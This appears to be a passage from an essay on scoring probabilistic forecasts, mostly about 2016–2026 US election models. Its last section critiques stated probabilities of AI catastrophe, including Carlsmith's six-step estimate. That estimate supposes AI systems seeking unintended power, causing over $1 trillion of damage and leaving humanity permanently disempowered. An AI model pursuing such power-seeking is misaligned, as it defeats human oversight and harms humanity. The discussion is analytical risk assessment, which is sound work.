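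Linzer added that every poll-based model had produced the same best guess, and that FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a better chance only because it trusted the polls less. But the forecasters' disagreement was about how far to trust the polls. Someone who correctly sees that the polls could easily be wrong has a better forecast, even if her best guess is the same as everyone else's.

Irizarry (2016) wrote in *Not all forecasters got it wrong* that "statistically speaking, Nate Silver, once again, got it right". He compared FiveThirtyEight's predicted margins in 16 competitive states with the results and found only one outside the predicted range. He assumed that these were 95 percent ranges, which should produce about one miss in 16. He later added a reader's correction that they were 80 percent ranges, which should produce about three, so the expected and actual numbers of misses agreed less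 closely than it had seemed.

Irizarry also argued that a forecaster who gives the favorite a 70 percent chance in each of ten elections should be wrong three times, and that if the favorite always wins, the 70 percent was wrong. This applies the standard of calibration too strictly. Even if 70 percent is right for each of ten independent elections, the chance of exactly three upsets is only 27 percent, and the chance of none is 3 percent.

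His argument about FiveThirtyEight's reasoning was stronger. The site had allowed for polls in different states missing in the same direction, which made its estimate of Trump's chance of winning Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan together much higher. FiveThirtyEight gave the same explanation. It had also allowed for the many voters who supported neither main candidate, about 12 percent in the final national polls compared with 3 percent in 2012. Silver had criticized forecasts above 90 percent even before the vote, so this defense didn't depend on hindsight.

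FiveThirtyEight went further and said that the outcome "validates important features of our approach", noting that its model had given Trump more than a 10 percent chance of winning the Electoral College while losing the popular vote. But this result supports the model only over rivals that gave it a lower probability. Crane and Martin also accuse the site of changing its story. It wrote before the vote that most of the possible outcomes "come up Clinton", and afterwards that there were "plenty of paths to victory for Trump". Both statements fit a forecast of 72 percent for Clinton, but they give readers very different impressions.

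Other forecasters blamed the polls. Natalie Jackson, who ran the Huffington Post forecast, wrote in HuffPost just after the election that "the model structure wasn't the problem" and that the data had been wrong in several key places. Her defense was that she had drawn a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence. But her 98 percent forecast of a Clinton win already included a judgment about how likely the polls were to mislead her. Polls showed Clinton ahead in enough states to win, so Trump's chance depended largely on those polls being wrong. FiveThirtyEight called the polling error modest by historical standards. The national polls missed by about 2 points, compared with 2.7 points in 2012, although polls in several Midwestern states missed by 4 to 6 points.

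Wang accepted part of the blame, writing in *Looking ahead* (Wang 2016) that "polls failed, and I amplified that failure". He had underestimated by a factor of five the error that polls in different states share, and he said this explained why his probability was 99 percent when other forecasts were lower.

Two forecasters can agree about a candidate's lead but give her very different chances of winning because they disagree about how reliable the polls are. As a simplified example, suppose she leads by 2.5 points in the state that will decide the election, and polling errors follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of those errors is 1 point, she has a 99 percent chance of winning. If it is 5 points, she has a 69 percent chance.

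Wang had discussed this uncertainty before the vote in the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability*. He said that a more cautious assumption would give about 95 percent, and that probabilities above 90 percent were hard to estimate. He thought small adjustments at that level might not matter for his purposes. But a forecast of 95 percent instead of 99 would have reduced the likelihood ratio against his forecast from 28 to 5.6.

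In 2016 Jackson had criticized her data and her trust in them, but in an article for the Center for Politics during the 2020 campaign, she criticized how her model handled uncertainty. The model had started at 84 percent for Clinton in early October and become more certain as Election Day approached, even though some polls showed the race getting closer. Its main allowance for uncertainty was the number of days left, and she had refused to add other sources of error because she considered them subjective. A reviewer could have questioned this approach before the vote. Jackson concluded that forecasters who exclude subjective judgment "will underestimate error", and that marketing such probabilities to the general public was "at best a disservice to the audience".

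### How the public reads a chance of winning

Jackson's worry about the public has experimental support. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes described an imaginary Senate race to 4,151 people. They randomly assigned each person to see a candidate's expected share of the vote, her chance of winning, or both. Both figures came from the same simulated polls, so an expected vote share of 55 percent corresponded to an 87 percent chance of winning.

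People who saw only the 55 percent share expected the candidate to get 56.5 percent of the vote on average. Those who saw only the 87 percent chance expected her to get 64.6 percent, a landslide. Among those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6 percent gave a vote share within a point of that number, apparently confusing the two. Among those who saw only a vote share, just 0.6 percent gave a share that close to the matching chance of winning. Silver complained of the same confusion in remarks quoted in Political Wire's *A Really Close Race* (2024), saying that some readers mistake a 55/45 forecast for a prediction of the vote.

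People who had seen the 87 percent figure put the candidate's chance of winning at 69.9 percent on average, so they weren't simply rounding it up to certainty. Even so, someone who expects a favorite to win 65 percent of the vote will see a narrow defeat as an enormous error. This may be one reason so many people said the 2016 forecasts had failed, although the polling errors were not unusually large.

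In a second experiment, 1,171 people played five rounds of a voting game. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and improved the team's chances, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw an expected vote share and a chance of winning, which the researchers varied at random. Compared with rounds where each team had a 50 percent chance of winning, voting was 3.4 percentage points lower when one team had a 70 percent chance and 6.9 points lower when it had a 90 percent chance. The expected vote share had no detectable effect.

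A forecast could therefore change the probability it is meant to describe, by leading some of the favorite's supporters to stay home. Clinton lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than a point each, so a much smaller effect than the one in the game could have mattered. But the game had small stakes and none of the loyalties of a real election, so we can't conclude from it that forecasts caused her to lose any of these states.

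### What a 50 percent forecast can be blamed for

Silver's final 2024 forecast gave Kamala Harris a 50.015 percent chance of beating Trump, and he described the race as "closer than a coin flip" (Liu 2024, *Nate Silver's final forecast*). Harris had won 40,012 of the 80,000 simulations, according to Dawn. With that many simulations, chance alone typically moves the count by about 140, so another run of the same model could easily have put Trump ahead. Other forecasters also had the race close to even. The Postrider's *How Did the 2024 Postrider Election Model Hold Up?* lists Harris's chances as 50 percent at FiveThirtyEight, which Silver had by then left, 53 at Split Ticket and 56 at The Economist.

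After Trump won in 2024, the historian Allan Lichtman, who had predicted a Harris victory, admitted that he was wrong. According to The Independent, he added that Silver would "try to squirm out of why he didn't see the election coming". Lichtman had made a yes-or-no prediction, which the result contradicted, whereas Silver had given each candidate about a 50% chance, so his forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.25 whoever won.

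Andrew Gelman, a statistician who worked on The Economist's forecast, thinks that checking whether a method picked the right winner is a poor test, even for methods that do name a winner. In the discussion below *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Gelman 2024), he points out that any method will get a lopsided election right and that picking the winner of a very close one takes luck. The test also ignores the margin of victory.

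A critic can still say that a 50 percent forecast left out useful evidence. ICPSR's *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race* describes a rival model that gave Harris only a 25 percent chance, using data on presidential approval and economic conditions in each state from 100 days before the election. Trump's victory favored this model over a 50 percent forecast by only 1.5 to 1, so the critic's case would have to rest mainly on showing that those data deserved more weight than Silver gave them.

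A critic can also examine how the forecast moved during the campaign. Gelman explains that a forecaster should never expect her own probability to rise or fall on average, because it should already account for any change she expects. If she gives one candidate 90 percent, there should be at most a one in nine chance that the other candidate will later reach 90 percent. A forecaster whose probabilities often swing that far was too confident early on. Silver's 2024 forecast easily passes this check because it stayed close to 50 percent for months.

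Forecasts can also be tested on their predictions for individual states. Suppose two forecasts give each candidate a 50 percent chance overall and in each of seven close states. One treats the states as independent, which gives Trump a 1 in 128 chance of winning all seven. The other treats polling errors as likely to run in the same direction across the states, and gives him a 1 in 8 chance. Trump won all seven main battleground states, which would favor the second forecast by 16 to 1, even though both gave him the same overall chance of winning the election.

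Silver defended his forecast partly by arguing, in *The model exactly predicted the most likely election map* (Silver 2024), that his model's value lay in estimating how accurate polls are and how their errors are related. The actual map was also the one that had come up most often in his simulations. That is a point in the model's favor, but the most common of many possible maps can still be improbable. Anyone who counts a matching map as a success should also count a wrong one as a failure, and according to Linzer, FiveThirtyEight's best guess in 2016 was the same wrong map as everyone else's.

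Split Ticket (2024) claimed that every quantitative model had got the 2024 presidential election broadly "correct". Split Ticket itself had Harris slightly ahead, so "correct" can't mean that every model favored the winner. It credited the models for relying on fairly accurate polls and allowing for related errors in different states. These are reasons to trust the models' methods, and they would have been equally good if Harris had narrowly won.

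### The higher number in 2026

Forecasters favored the Democrats to win both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and the Democrats won both. They took between 255 and 260 of the 435 House seats, according to an early count by the forecaster G. Elliott Morris. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) reports a Senate majority of 56 to 44.

Morris's site, FiftyPlusOne, had given the Democrats a 98 percent chance of winning the House and a 79 percent chance of winning the Senate. Silver's newsletter, Silver Bulletin, gave them 96 percent for the House and 82 percent for the Senate. The lowest House forecast that Morris compared was Decision Desk HQ's 84 percent, and The Economist gave the Democrats about an even chance of winning the Senate. Morris compared his average probabilities over the campaign with those of the prediction markets Polymarket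 and Kalshi in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris 2026), and wrote that "the higher number was the better one".

That is true if the standard is closeness to the outcome, but the same standard would make 100 percent the best forecast. The result was weak evidence about who forecasts well. The likelihood ratio between FiftyPlusOne's 98 percent for the House and Decision Desk HQ's 84 percent is only 1.17. For the Senate, the ratio between Silver Bulletin's 82 percent and an even chance is 1.64. A Republican victory in the House would have been much stronger evidence, favoring Decision Desk HQ over FiftyPlusOne by 8 to 1.

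Morris also reported that his forecasts for control of each chamber had beaten Kalshi's on all 95 days from the start of August to the election. These were not 95 separate successes, because each day's forecasts concerned the same two outcomes. FiftyPlusOne was more confident of Democratic victories than Kalshi throughout that period, so the Democrats' wins guaranteed that it would beat Kalshi every day, and it would have lost every day if the Republicans had held both chambers.

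Morris mistakenly wrote that FiftyPlusOne's Brier score would be 0 if its forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Perfectly calibrated forecasts of 98 percent score about 0.02 on average, and those of 79 percent score about 0.17. Any forecast of about 98 percent scores close to FiftyPlusOne's 0.0003 for the House when the event happens, so that score was not a sign of near-perfect calibration. He did acknowledge that all the House forecasts had performed respectably and that small differences in modeling could have changed their order.

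Ebanks, Katz and King (2026) set a very different standard for another 2026 forecast. In *ElectIt*, they say that to prove their model wrong, people must look at its forecasts as a whole and "not any one election or quantity". They propose to judge the model by its calibration, and add that if it makes no mistakes, its probabilities were underconfident. This standard prevents them from claiming too much credit for a single success but, taken literally, it also protects them too well from a single failure. If they had given the Republicans a 1 percent chance of holding the House and the Republicans had held it, that would have been a good reason to doubt the model.

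### Praise for forecasts built on inaccurate polls

The polls did worse in 2026 than the forecasts' success suggests. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris 2026) reports that national House polls had the Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the last three weeks, while they were on course to win by about 14. Across individual races and the national House vote, the Democrats beat their polls by an average of 3.5 points, the fourth-largest miss since 1998, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. Stevenson compared five pollsters in the six closest Senate races and found average errors from 2.1 to 7.15 points. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats.

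The national polls had therefore missed by about 5 points, compared with about 2 in 2016, but this time the error made the favorite's victory larger. An equally large error in the other direction would have left the Democrats only about 4 points ahead. *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026) reports that both FiftyPlusOne and ElectIt estimated that the Democrats needed a lead of about that size to win half the House seats. With such an error, control of the House would have been close to a toss-up.

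Control of the Senate also depended on the direction of the polling error. Before the vote, Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quoted Morris as expecting 54 Democratic seats if the polls missed as they had in the last two midterms, but only 50, short of a majority, if they missed as they had in recent presidential elections.

Morris also said that a Republican victory in the House would require a larger polling miss than any on record. By Fisher's figures, the polls would have had to overstate the Democrats' lead by about 5 points, but they instead understated it by about that much. If FiftyPlusOne considered errors in the two directions equally likely, its 98 percent forecast implied only about a 2 percent chance that the polls would understate the lead by so much. The winning forecast may therefore have been too confident about the polls. This calculation is rough because it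 uses rounded figures, and it would be unfair if the model expected the polls to understate the Democrats. Morris had warned in September that they might, because of how pollsters were adjusting their samples. After the vote, however, he mostly blamed pollsters' methods of predicting who would vote.

A forecaster who allows for polling errors in both directions hasn't reasoned badly just because one occurs. But the same standard should apply to both elections, so if Wang and Jackson could not blame the polls for their 2016 forecasts, forecasters in 2026 can't take credit for a polling error that happened to help their favorite.

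Early scorecards for 2026 covered more than control of the two chambers, and their rankings differed. Morris compared forecasts on six measures and ranked Silver Bulletin first and his own site, FiftyPlusOne, second. A day later, he reported in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris 2026) that the newspaper's analysis had put his site first. The same analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that prediction markets did no better than the forecasts for most of the campaign but did better near Election Day, when polls and forecasts had become stale.

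Scorecards that include individual races cover many more outcomes, but polls can miss in the same direction across races. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of the 22 Senate races that Morris examined. A forecaster who leaned slightly toward the Democrats everywhere would have scored better in most of those races, whether through insight or luck.

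## How many elections it takes to tell good forecasters from bad

A forecaster who leaned toward the Democrats in 2026 may have been insightful or lucky, and more elections should eventually show which. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated that this would take anywhere from decades to millennia for presidential forecasts.

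### A forecaster against a coin

Nate Silver had compared uninformed pundits to a coin flip, so Grimmer and colleagues imagined a pundit who picks the winner of each presidential election by flipping a coin. They asked how many elections it would take before a skilled forecaster had a 95 percent chance of having called more winners than this pundit.

Three assumptions favor the forecaster: her skill never changes, the pundit knows nothing that she knows, and the elections are independent. Each election then provides as much information about her skill as possible.

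Suppose a forecaster calls 75 percent of elections correctly, as FiveThirtyEight did by naming three of the four winners from 2008 to 2020, and a pundit calls half of them correctly. After one election, the forecaster is ahead only if she was right and the pundit was wrong, and the chance of that is 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5 percent. She has a 12.5 percent chance of being behind and a 50 percent chance of being tied. Her chance of being ahead doesn't pass 95 percent until the 24th election.

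| Elections the forecaster calls correctly | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

These forecasters only name winners. To compare forecasters who give probabilities, Grimmer and colleagues imagined the same election happening again and again, with the favorite always having an 89 percent chance of winning, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. One forecaster always says 89 percent, so she is perfectly calibrated, and a rival always gives a lower number. She needs 28 years to have a 95 percent chance of a better Brier score than a rival who says 50 percent, 204 years against one who says 75 percent, and 2,588 years against one who says 85 percent.

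The last figure is so large because a forecast of 89 percent gets a better Brier score than one of 85 percent only if the favorite wins more than 87 percent of the elections, the midpoint between the two forecasts. In the long run the favorite wins 89 percent, but over a small number of elections, sampling noise can easily bring its win rate down to 87 percent or lower. It takes 647 elections to make this unlikely enough.

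Grimmer and colleagues are wrong that absolute error gives identical results. Under absolute error, a forecast of 89 percent beats one of 85 percent whenever the favorite has won more than half the elections, which has a 97 percent chance of being true after only three. But absolute error is not strictly proper, so a forecaster who always said 100 percent would beat the perfectly calibrated one just as quickly. The relevant figure is therefore the larger number of elections needed under the Brier score.

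### Fifty states and one polling error

Each presidential election also produces a result in every state, but these results provide fewer than 50 independent tests of a forecaster. Polls often miss in the same direction across states, so a forecaster's mistakes in different states tend to be related.

Grimmer and colleagues show the effect with a simplified model in which a forecaster is equally likely to call any state correctly. Suppose she makes calls in *N* states in each of *T* elections, and we use the proportion she gets right to estimate her accuracy. The variance of that estimate is

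σ²(1 − ρ)/(*NT*) + σ²ρ/*T*,

where σ² is the variance of a single call, coded 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and ρ is the correlation between her calls in any two states in the same election. Adding states reduces σ²(1 − ρ)/(*NT*). But σ²ρ/*T* doesn't contain *N*, so only more elections can reduce it.

Suppose her true accuracy is 90 percent and ρ is 0.2. Then σ² is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the variance after one election with 50 states is 0.00144 + 0.018, or about 0.0194. The standard deviation is therefore 14 percentage points, compared with 4 if the calls were independent. The 50 states provide only as much information as 4.6 independent ones, and even a million states would provide less than 5 independent ones.

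Counting county results doesn't solve the problem, because neighboring counties are likely to share the same polling errors. The simplified model also overstates how much evidence states provide. Any sensible forecaster will correctly call the many states that are safe for one party, so most of the evidence comes from a few close ones. A forecaster can also do better than a rival on the average state but worse at predicting who becomes president, which depends on a few large swing states.

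For a more realistic test, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and used it to generate 40,000 sequences of 1,000 elections. The polls and economic conditions never changed, so only chance made the results differ. They compared a forecaster who knew the true probabilities with four rivals. Three used real 2020 forecasts from The Cycle, The Economist and the betting market PredictIt, and the fourth repeated FiveThirtyEight's forecast from 2016. The table shows how many years of elections they needed to distinguish the true model's record from each rival's.

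| Rival forecast | Brier score on states | States called correctly | Squared error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cycle | 68 | 220 | 2,116 |
| The Economist | 84 | 1,268 | 1,208 |
| PredictIt | 88 | 92 | 132 |
| FiveThirtyEight 2016 | 56 | 108 | 116 |

The rivals do worse here only because the simulation assumes that FiveThirtyEight's model is correct, so the table doesn't show which forecaster is better in the real world. State probabilities do make it easier to tell forecasters apart. With them, telling FiveThirtyEight's model from The Economist's takes 84 years instead of 1,208. But it would still take 56 years to detect a forecaster who had reused the forecast from the previous election.

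Forecasters can test their models on more outcomes by looking beyond the presidency. Ebanks and colleagues use every House result since 1946 and check their model by forecasting one election ahead. But using other races raises the reference class problem again. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that success in forecasting congressional races, or sports, is much evidence of success in forecasting presidential ones, because models that work well in one setting often fail in another.

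### Margins instead of winners

Andrew Gelman's reply, *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), accepts the paper's arithmetic but objects that recording only who won discards most of the evidence. A forecaster who predicted that Ronald Reagan would get about 60 percent of the two-party vote in 1984 did much more than name the winner. Gelman also sees no reason to require a 95 percent chance that the better forecaster has the better record. The forecaster who calls 75 percent of elections correctly has an 81 percent chance of being ahead of the coin flipper after nine elections, though nine elections take 36 years.

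Gelman thinks forecasters have already done better than coin flips. The political scientist Steven Rosenstone published a forecasting model in 1983 that used conditions such as the state of the economy. Models of this kind correctly predicted the next four presidential elections, none of which was close. Flipping a coin has seemed a reasonable way to forecast elections since 2000 only because most of them have been nearly tied.

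Grimmer and colleagues answered that if Rosenstone's method calls 85 percent of elections correctly, it would take 48 years to distinguish it from a coin flip. Someone who began making such forecasts in 1980 would have to wait until 2028. It would take even longer to show that the method beats a pundit who recognizes the obvious elections. Their answer is correct if we judge forecasts only by whether they pick the winner, since a coin has a 1 in 16 chance of calling four elections in a row. But it doesn't address Gelman's objection that we should judge forecasts by more than that.

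The size of a win can be much more informative than the win alone. In the earlier example, the candidate leads by 2.5 points in the deciding state. Suppose one forecaster expects a typical polling error of 1 point and gives her a 99 percent chance of winning, while another expects an error of 5 points and gives her 69 percent. A win by itself favors the first forecaster by 1.4 to 1. But if she wins by 5.5 points, the polls have missed by 3 points, three times what the first forecaster considered typical, and the margin favors the second forecaster by 15 to 1.

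G. Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, also wanted to grade forecasts by vote share, but he thought a coin flip was the wrong baseline. He argued that someone guessing at random would lose to FiveThirtyEight because they wouldn't know that Wyoming will vote Republican and Connecticut Democratic. He proposed comparing forecasters with a "smarter pundit" who expects each state to vote as it did last time, with some allowance for change. This pundit is much harder to beat and would have called 48 states correctly in 2012. Morris still expected forecasters graded on vote share to outperform such a pundit fairly soon.

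Gelman reaches the same conclusion as the paper about serious forecasts. He finds it "pretty much impossible" to choose among reasonable forecasts by their results, and says there is "just no way to know" whether his own work for The Economist is the best. He does think results can discredit a very bad forecast, such as the 99 percent chance given to Clinton in 2016.

The record of vote-share forecasts supports him. Grimmer and colleagues compared forecasts built on polls with ones built on "fundamentals", such as economic growth and the record of the party in power. The poll-based forecasts were closer to the result in 2008 and 2012, and the average fundamentals forecast was closer in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the average errors were 0.9 points for the polls and 1.0 for the fundamentals. The comparison is also uneven, because averaging ten or more fundamentals forecasts cancels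 some of their errors, and the poll-based forecasts were not averaged in this way.

Testing a model's predicted vote shares against actual margins also has a limitation that Gelman's reply doesn't resolve. The model's probability of a win can depend on assumptions that ordinary margins reveal little about. Suppose two forecasters agree that a candidate leads by 6 points. One expects polling errors to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The other expects the same in 95 percent of elections, but a standard deviation of 10 points in the remaining 5 percent, when something goes badly wrong. The first gives her about a 0.135 percent chance of losing, and the second gives her about 1.5 percent, eleven times as much.

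If she wins by 5 points, that margin favors the first forecaster by only 1.04 to 1. Ten elections with errors of the same size would favor him by about 1.5 to 1. The two forecasters disagree about how often polls fail badly, and elections in which the polls do reasonably well provide very little evidence about that. Presidential forecasters must also convert vote shares into electoral votes, and they can misjudge that step even if they get the national vote exactly right.

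Good models have done better than a coin flip, as Gelman says, but Grimmer and colleagues are right that this doesn't show that the models' win probabilities are accurate. They wrote to him that it is "a leap" from a model's usefulness to its probabilities. Gelman mostly agreed, though he thought they slightly overstated the case when they said nobody could know whether the probabilities matched reality.

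### Trading against the market

The economist Rajiv Sethi proposed testing forecasts against market prices. In *Evaluating Prediction Mechanisms* (2024), Sethi, Seager and colleagues imagine a trader who believes a model and uses its forecasts to bet on a prediction market. If the model gives a candidate 60 percent and the market price is 50 cents, the trader buys tickets that pay a dollar if the candidate wins. The trader adjusts this position whenever the forecast or the price changes, and the final profit or loss measures the model's accuracy. This resembles the bets of Shafer's skeptic, except that the bets now test the market's odds. In his response to Gelman, Sethi said he suspected that a coin-flip forecaster "would lose very substantial sums". A trader who believed that forecaster would, for example, keep buying Democratic tickets in Wyoming.

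Trading also penalizes predictable swings, which can improve a model's average daily Brier score. Suppose a model jumps from 50 to 60 percent for a candidate after every party convention and then predictably falls back. If she wins, its Brier score is 0.16 on the days at 60 percent and 0.25 on the others, so the jump improves its average. A trader who follows the model buys tickets during the jump and sells them afterward. If the market price hasn't moved, the trader gains nothing, and if the price rose and fell with the model, the trader loses money by buying high and selling low.

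Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, applied the test to the 2024 elections, using models from FiveThirtyEight, The Economist and Silver Bulletin and prices from Polymarket. No model beat the market on who would become president, but some beat it convincingly in less prominent races.

Crane and Strumpf (2026) found much the same in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, using prices from Kalshi in the last month of that campaign. A trader who believed any of the poll-based models would have lost money on the presidency, nationally and in the battleground states, and roughly broken even on the Senate. A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight in 24 House districts would have made a profit. Those House markets had opened only six days before the election and drew less than $250,000 in total, so they were probably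 easier to beat.

Crane and Strumpf say that Kalshi outperformed the forecasters "decisively". On the national race, the average daily Brier scores were between 0.166 and 0.185 for Kalshi and three other betting markets, and between 0.241 and 0.252 for the models. But a forecaster who gave Trump the same chance every day, somewhere from 57 to 59 percent, would have scored about as well as the markets, and his victory was less than 1.2 times as likely under a 59 percent forecast as under a 50 percent one. The battleground states add little evidence, because the models' errors there were correlated.

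In a 2025 post about the trading test, also titled *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Gelman likewise wrote that months of daily prices still amount to "a sample of size 1". He was fairly sure that The Economist would have done better with a colleague's more complicated version of the model, so one decision could have changed the test's result. He had argued in *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022) that a national election provides only one data point, because the results of its races are so closely related.

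The trading test is also limited because it measures a model only against the market. If traders and modelers trust the same misleading polls, their probabilities may agree and nobody will make much money, however wrong both are. Published forecasts also influence market prices. Gelman expects markets to do better with unusual events, such as Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 race, and models to do better at estimating how much a new poll should change the odds. According to abstracts quoted in Gelman's 2024 post, older research by the political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien found that poll-based forecasts beat market prices once adjusted for the tendency of early leads to shrink.

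Morris ran FiveThirtyEight's model in 2024, and a trader who used it to bet on the presidency would have lost money. He reported that a trader who used his new FiftyPlusOne model to bet on control of Congress in the 2026 midterms would have made money. Both models gave the Democrats better chances than the markets did, so a trader with no model who simply bet on the Democrats both times would also have lost in 2024 and won in 2026.

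## Grounds for criticizing a stated probability of AI catastrophe

An election forecaster gets a result every two years, but someone who says there is a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity may wait decades for an outcome. If the event happens, no one will be alive to score the forecast. Critics therefore have to find fault with the number before the outcome is known, as a reviewer could have done with Wang's 99 percent forecast before the 2016 vote.

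A *p(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. AI researchers had exchanged such figures for years, but the figures reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. The table compares his estimate with other figures from that article and from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

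| Person | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction | ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction | not given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not given |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "doom" | not given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom" | not given |

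The AI researcher Yann LeCun offers only a comparison, calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton says anyone who gives a probability of doom, presumably including himself, is "just making a wild guess".

### Vagueness

Hubinger's 10 percent for extinction within ten years may not conflict with Amodei's 25 percent for things going really badly. Extinction is one way for things to go really badly, so the same person could hold both figures. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others include the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control. Someone who expects AI to kill almost everybody but spare a few thousand people could honestly put the chance of extinction near zero.

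Stating a probability of catastrophe without a deadline can make one opinion look like two. Suppose a person thinks that each year, if no catastrophe has happened yet, there is a 1 percent chance of one. Her probability is just under 10 percent for the next ten years and about 52 percent by 2100.

People also leave out the conditions attached to a probability. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports Hubinger's figure as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition missing from the Axios account. If the risk is 10 percent without safeguards and 1 percent with them, and the two situations are equally likely, the overall probability is 5.5 percent. Similarly, two people who agree about everything could give different figures if one says 2 percent because she expects governments to stop dangerous projects and the other says 30 percent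 on the assumption that they won't.

Defenders reply that a listener can usually clear up the vagueness by asking what the speaker means, and that "I'm worried about AI" is vaguer still. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith admits in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that his claims are too loosely worded for a prediction market, but warns that very precise versions can leave out scenarios that people care about. Still, two figures cannot be compared as answers to the same question until someone specifies the event and the deadline. LeCun's comparison has this problem too, since it has no deadline and depends on how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is.

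### Conflict with the speaker's other numbers

A stated probability of AI catastrophe can contradict other things the speaker has said. If someone gives a 20 percent chance that superintelligent AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050, but only a 15 percent chance that anyone will build such AI by then, at least one of those numbers is wrong. Someone's probability of a catastrophe within ten years also can't be higher than their probability of one within the century.

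Very low figures can be criticized in the same way. Suppose someone gives superintelligent AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050, and a 10 percent chance that people will lose control of it if it does. Together, these give a 5 percent chance of losing control. If she also puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.001 percent, her figures imply that a loss of control would have at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of leading to extinction. Her estimates are consistent, but they commit her to a bold claim that she may not have noticed.

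Nobody can exploit an incoherent p(doom) by betting, because nobody would collect if humanity died out, but the accuracy argument for coherence still applies. As with de Finetti's numerologist, however, coherence excludes very little, since a person can coherently hold a p(doom) of 0.001 percent or 99.99 percent.

### Faults in the steps

Carlsmith shows how he reached his number, so critics can examine each part of the estimate. He considers one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and breaks it into six steps. He gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

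| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
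| This ends in nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 percent. It is the product of the probabilities given to each step, so halving any one of them halves the total. A critic who accepts everything except the 40 percent given to the third step should arrive at about 2.6 percent if they would give that step 20 percent, or about 10 percent if they would give it 80.

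Small errors in the same direction also compound. Lowering each of the first five figures by ten percentage points would make the overall probability 1.8 percent, and raising each by ten points would make it 12 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates of his own, the overall probability ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is also valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith warns that people find this hard to imagine, and so may treat the steps as more independent than they are. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of three dangerous steps has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Each step considered alone has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. The correct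 figure is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5 percent. It is higher because once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, which makes the next step much more likely than it seemed at the start.

Dependence can also make a later step less likely. A trillion dollars of damage would frighten governments and companies into acting, and their response would lower the probability of the next step. Carlsmith allows for this when he gives the fifth step only 40 percent.

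The number of steps in an argument also affects the probability it produces. Someone unwilling to give any step more than 90 percent will get at most about 35 percent from a ten-step argument for catastrophe, and about 12 percent from a twenty-step one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, calls this kind of error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". The same habit can also make catastrophe seem more likely. If that person instead lists ten things that must all go right for humanity to survive, she will put the chance of disaster at about 65 percent or more.

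Carlsmith tried to guard against bias by restating his argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and by listing what would have to be true for things to go well. All the versions gave about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. He doubts that this removed much bias, because he was already used to his six-step version. The three-step version requires less to happen than the six-step version, so its probability should be at least as high, but it multiplies to 4.6 percent and the six-step version to 5.1. The difference is far too small to matter to someone who rounds to 5 percent, but a coherence check can find this kind of inconsistency.

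He defends using steps on the grounds that some outcomes depend on many conditions, which an argument with only one or two steps can hide. He also points out that 5 percent is a lower limit for this kind of catastrophe, which could happen without all six steps. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The figure leaves out people deliberately using AI to do harm, so a critic can't treat it as an estimate of every AI catastrophe.

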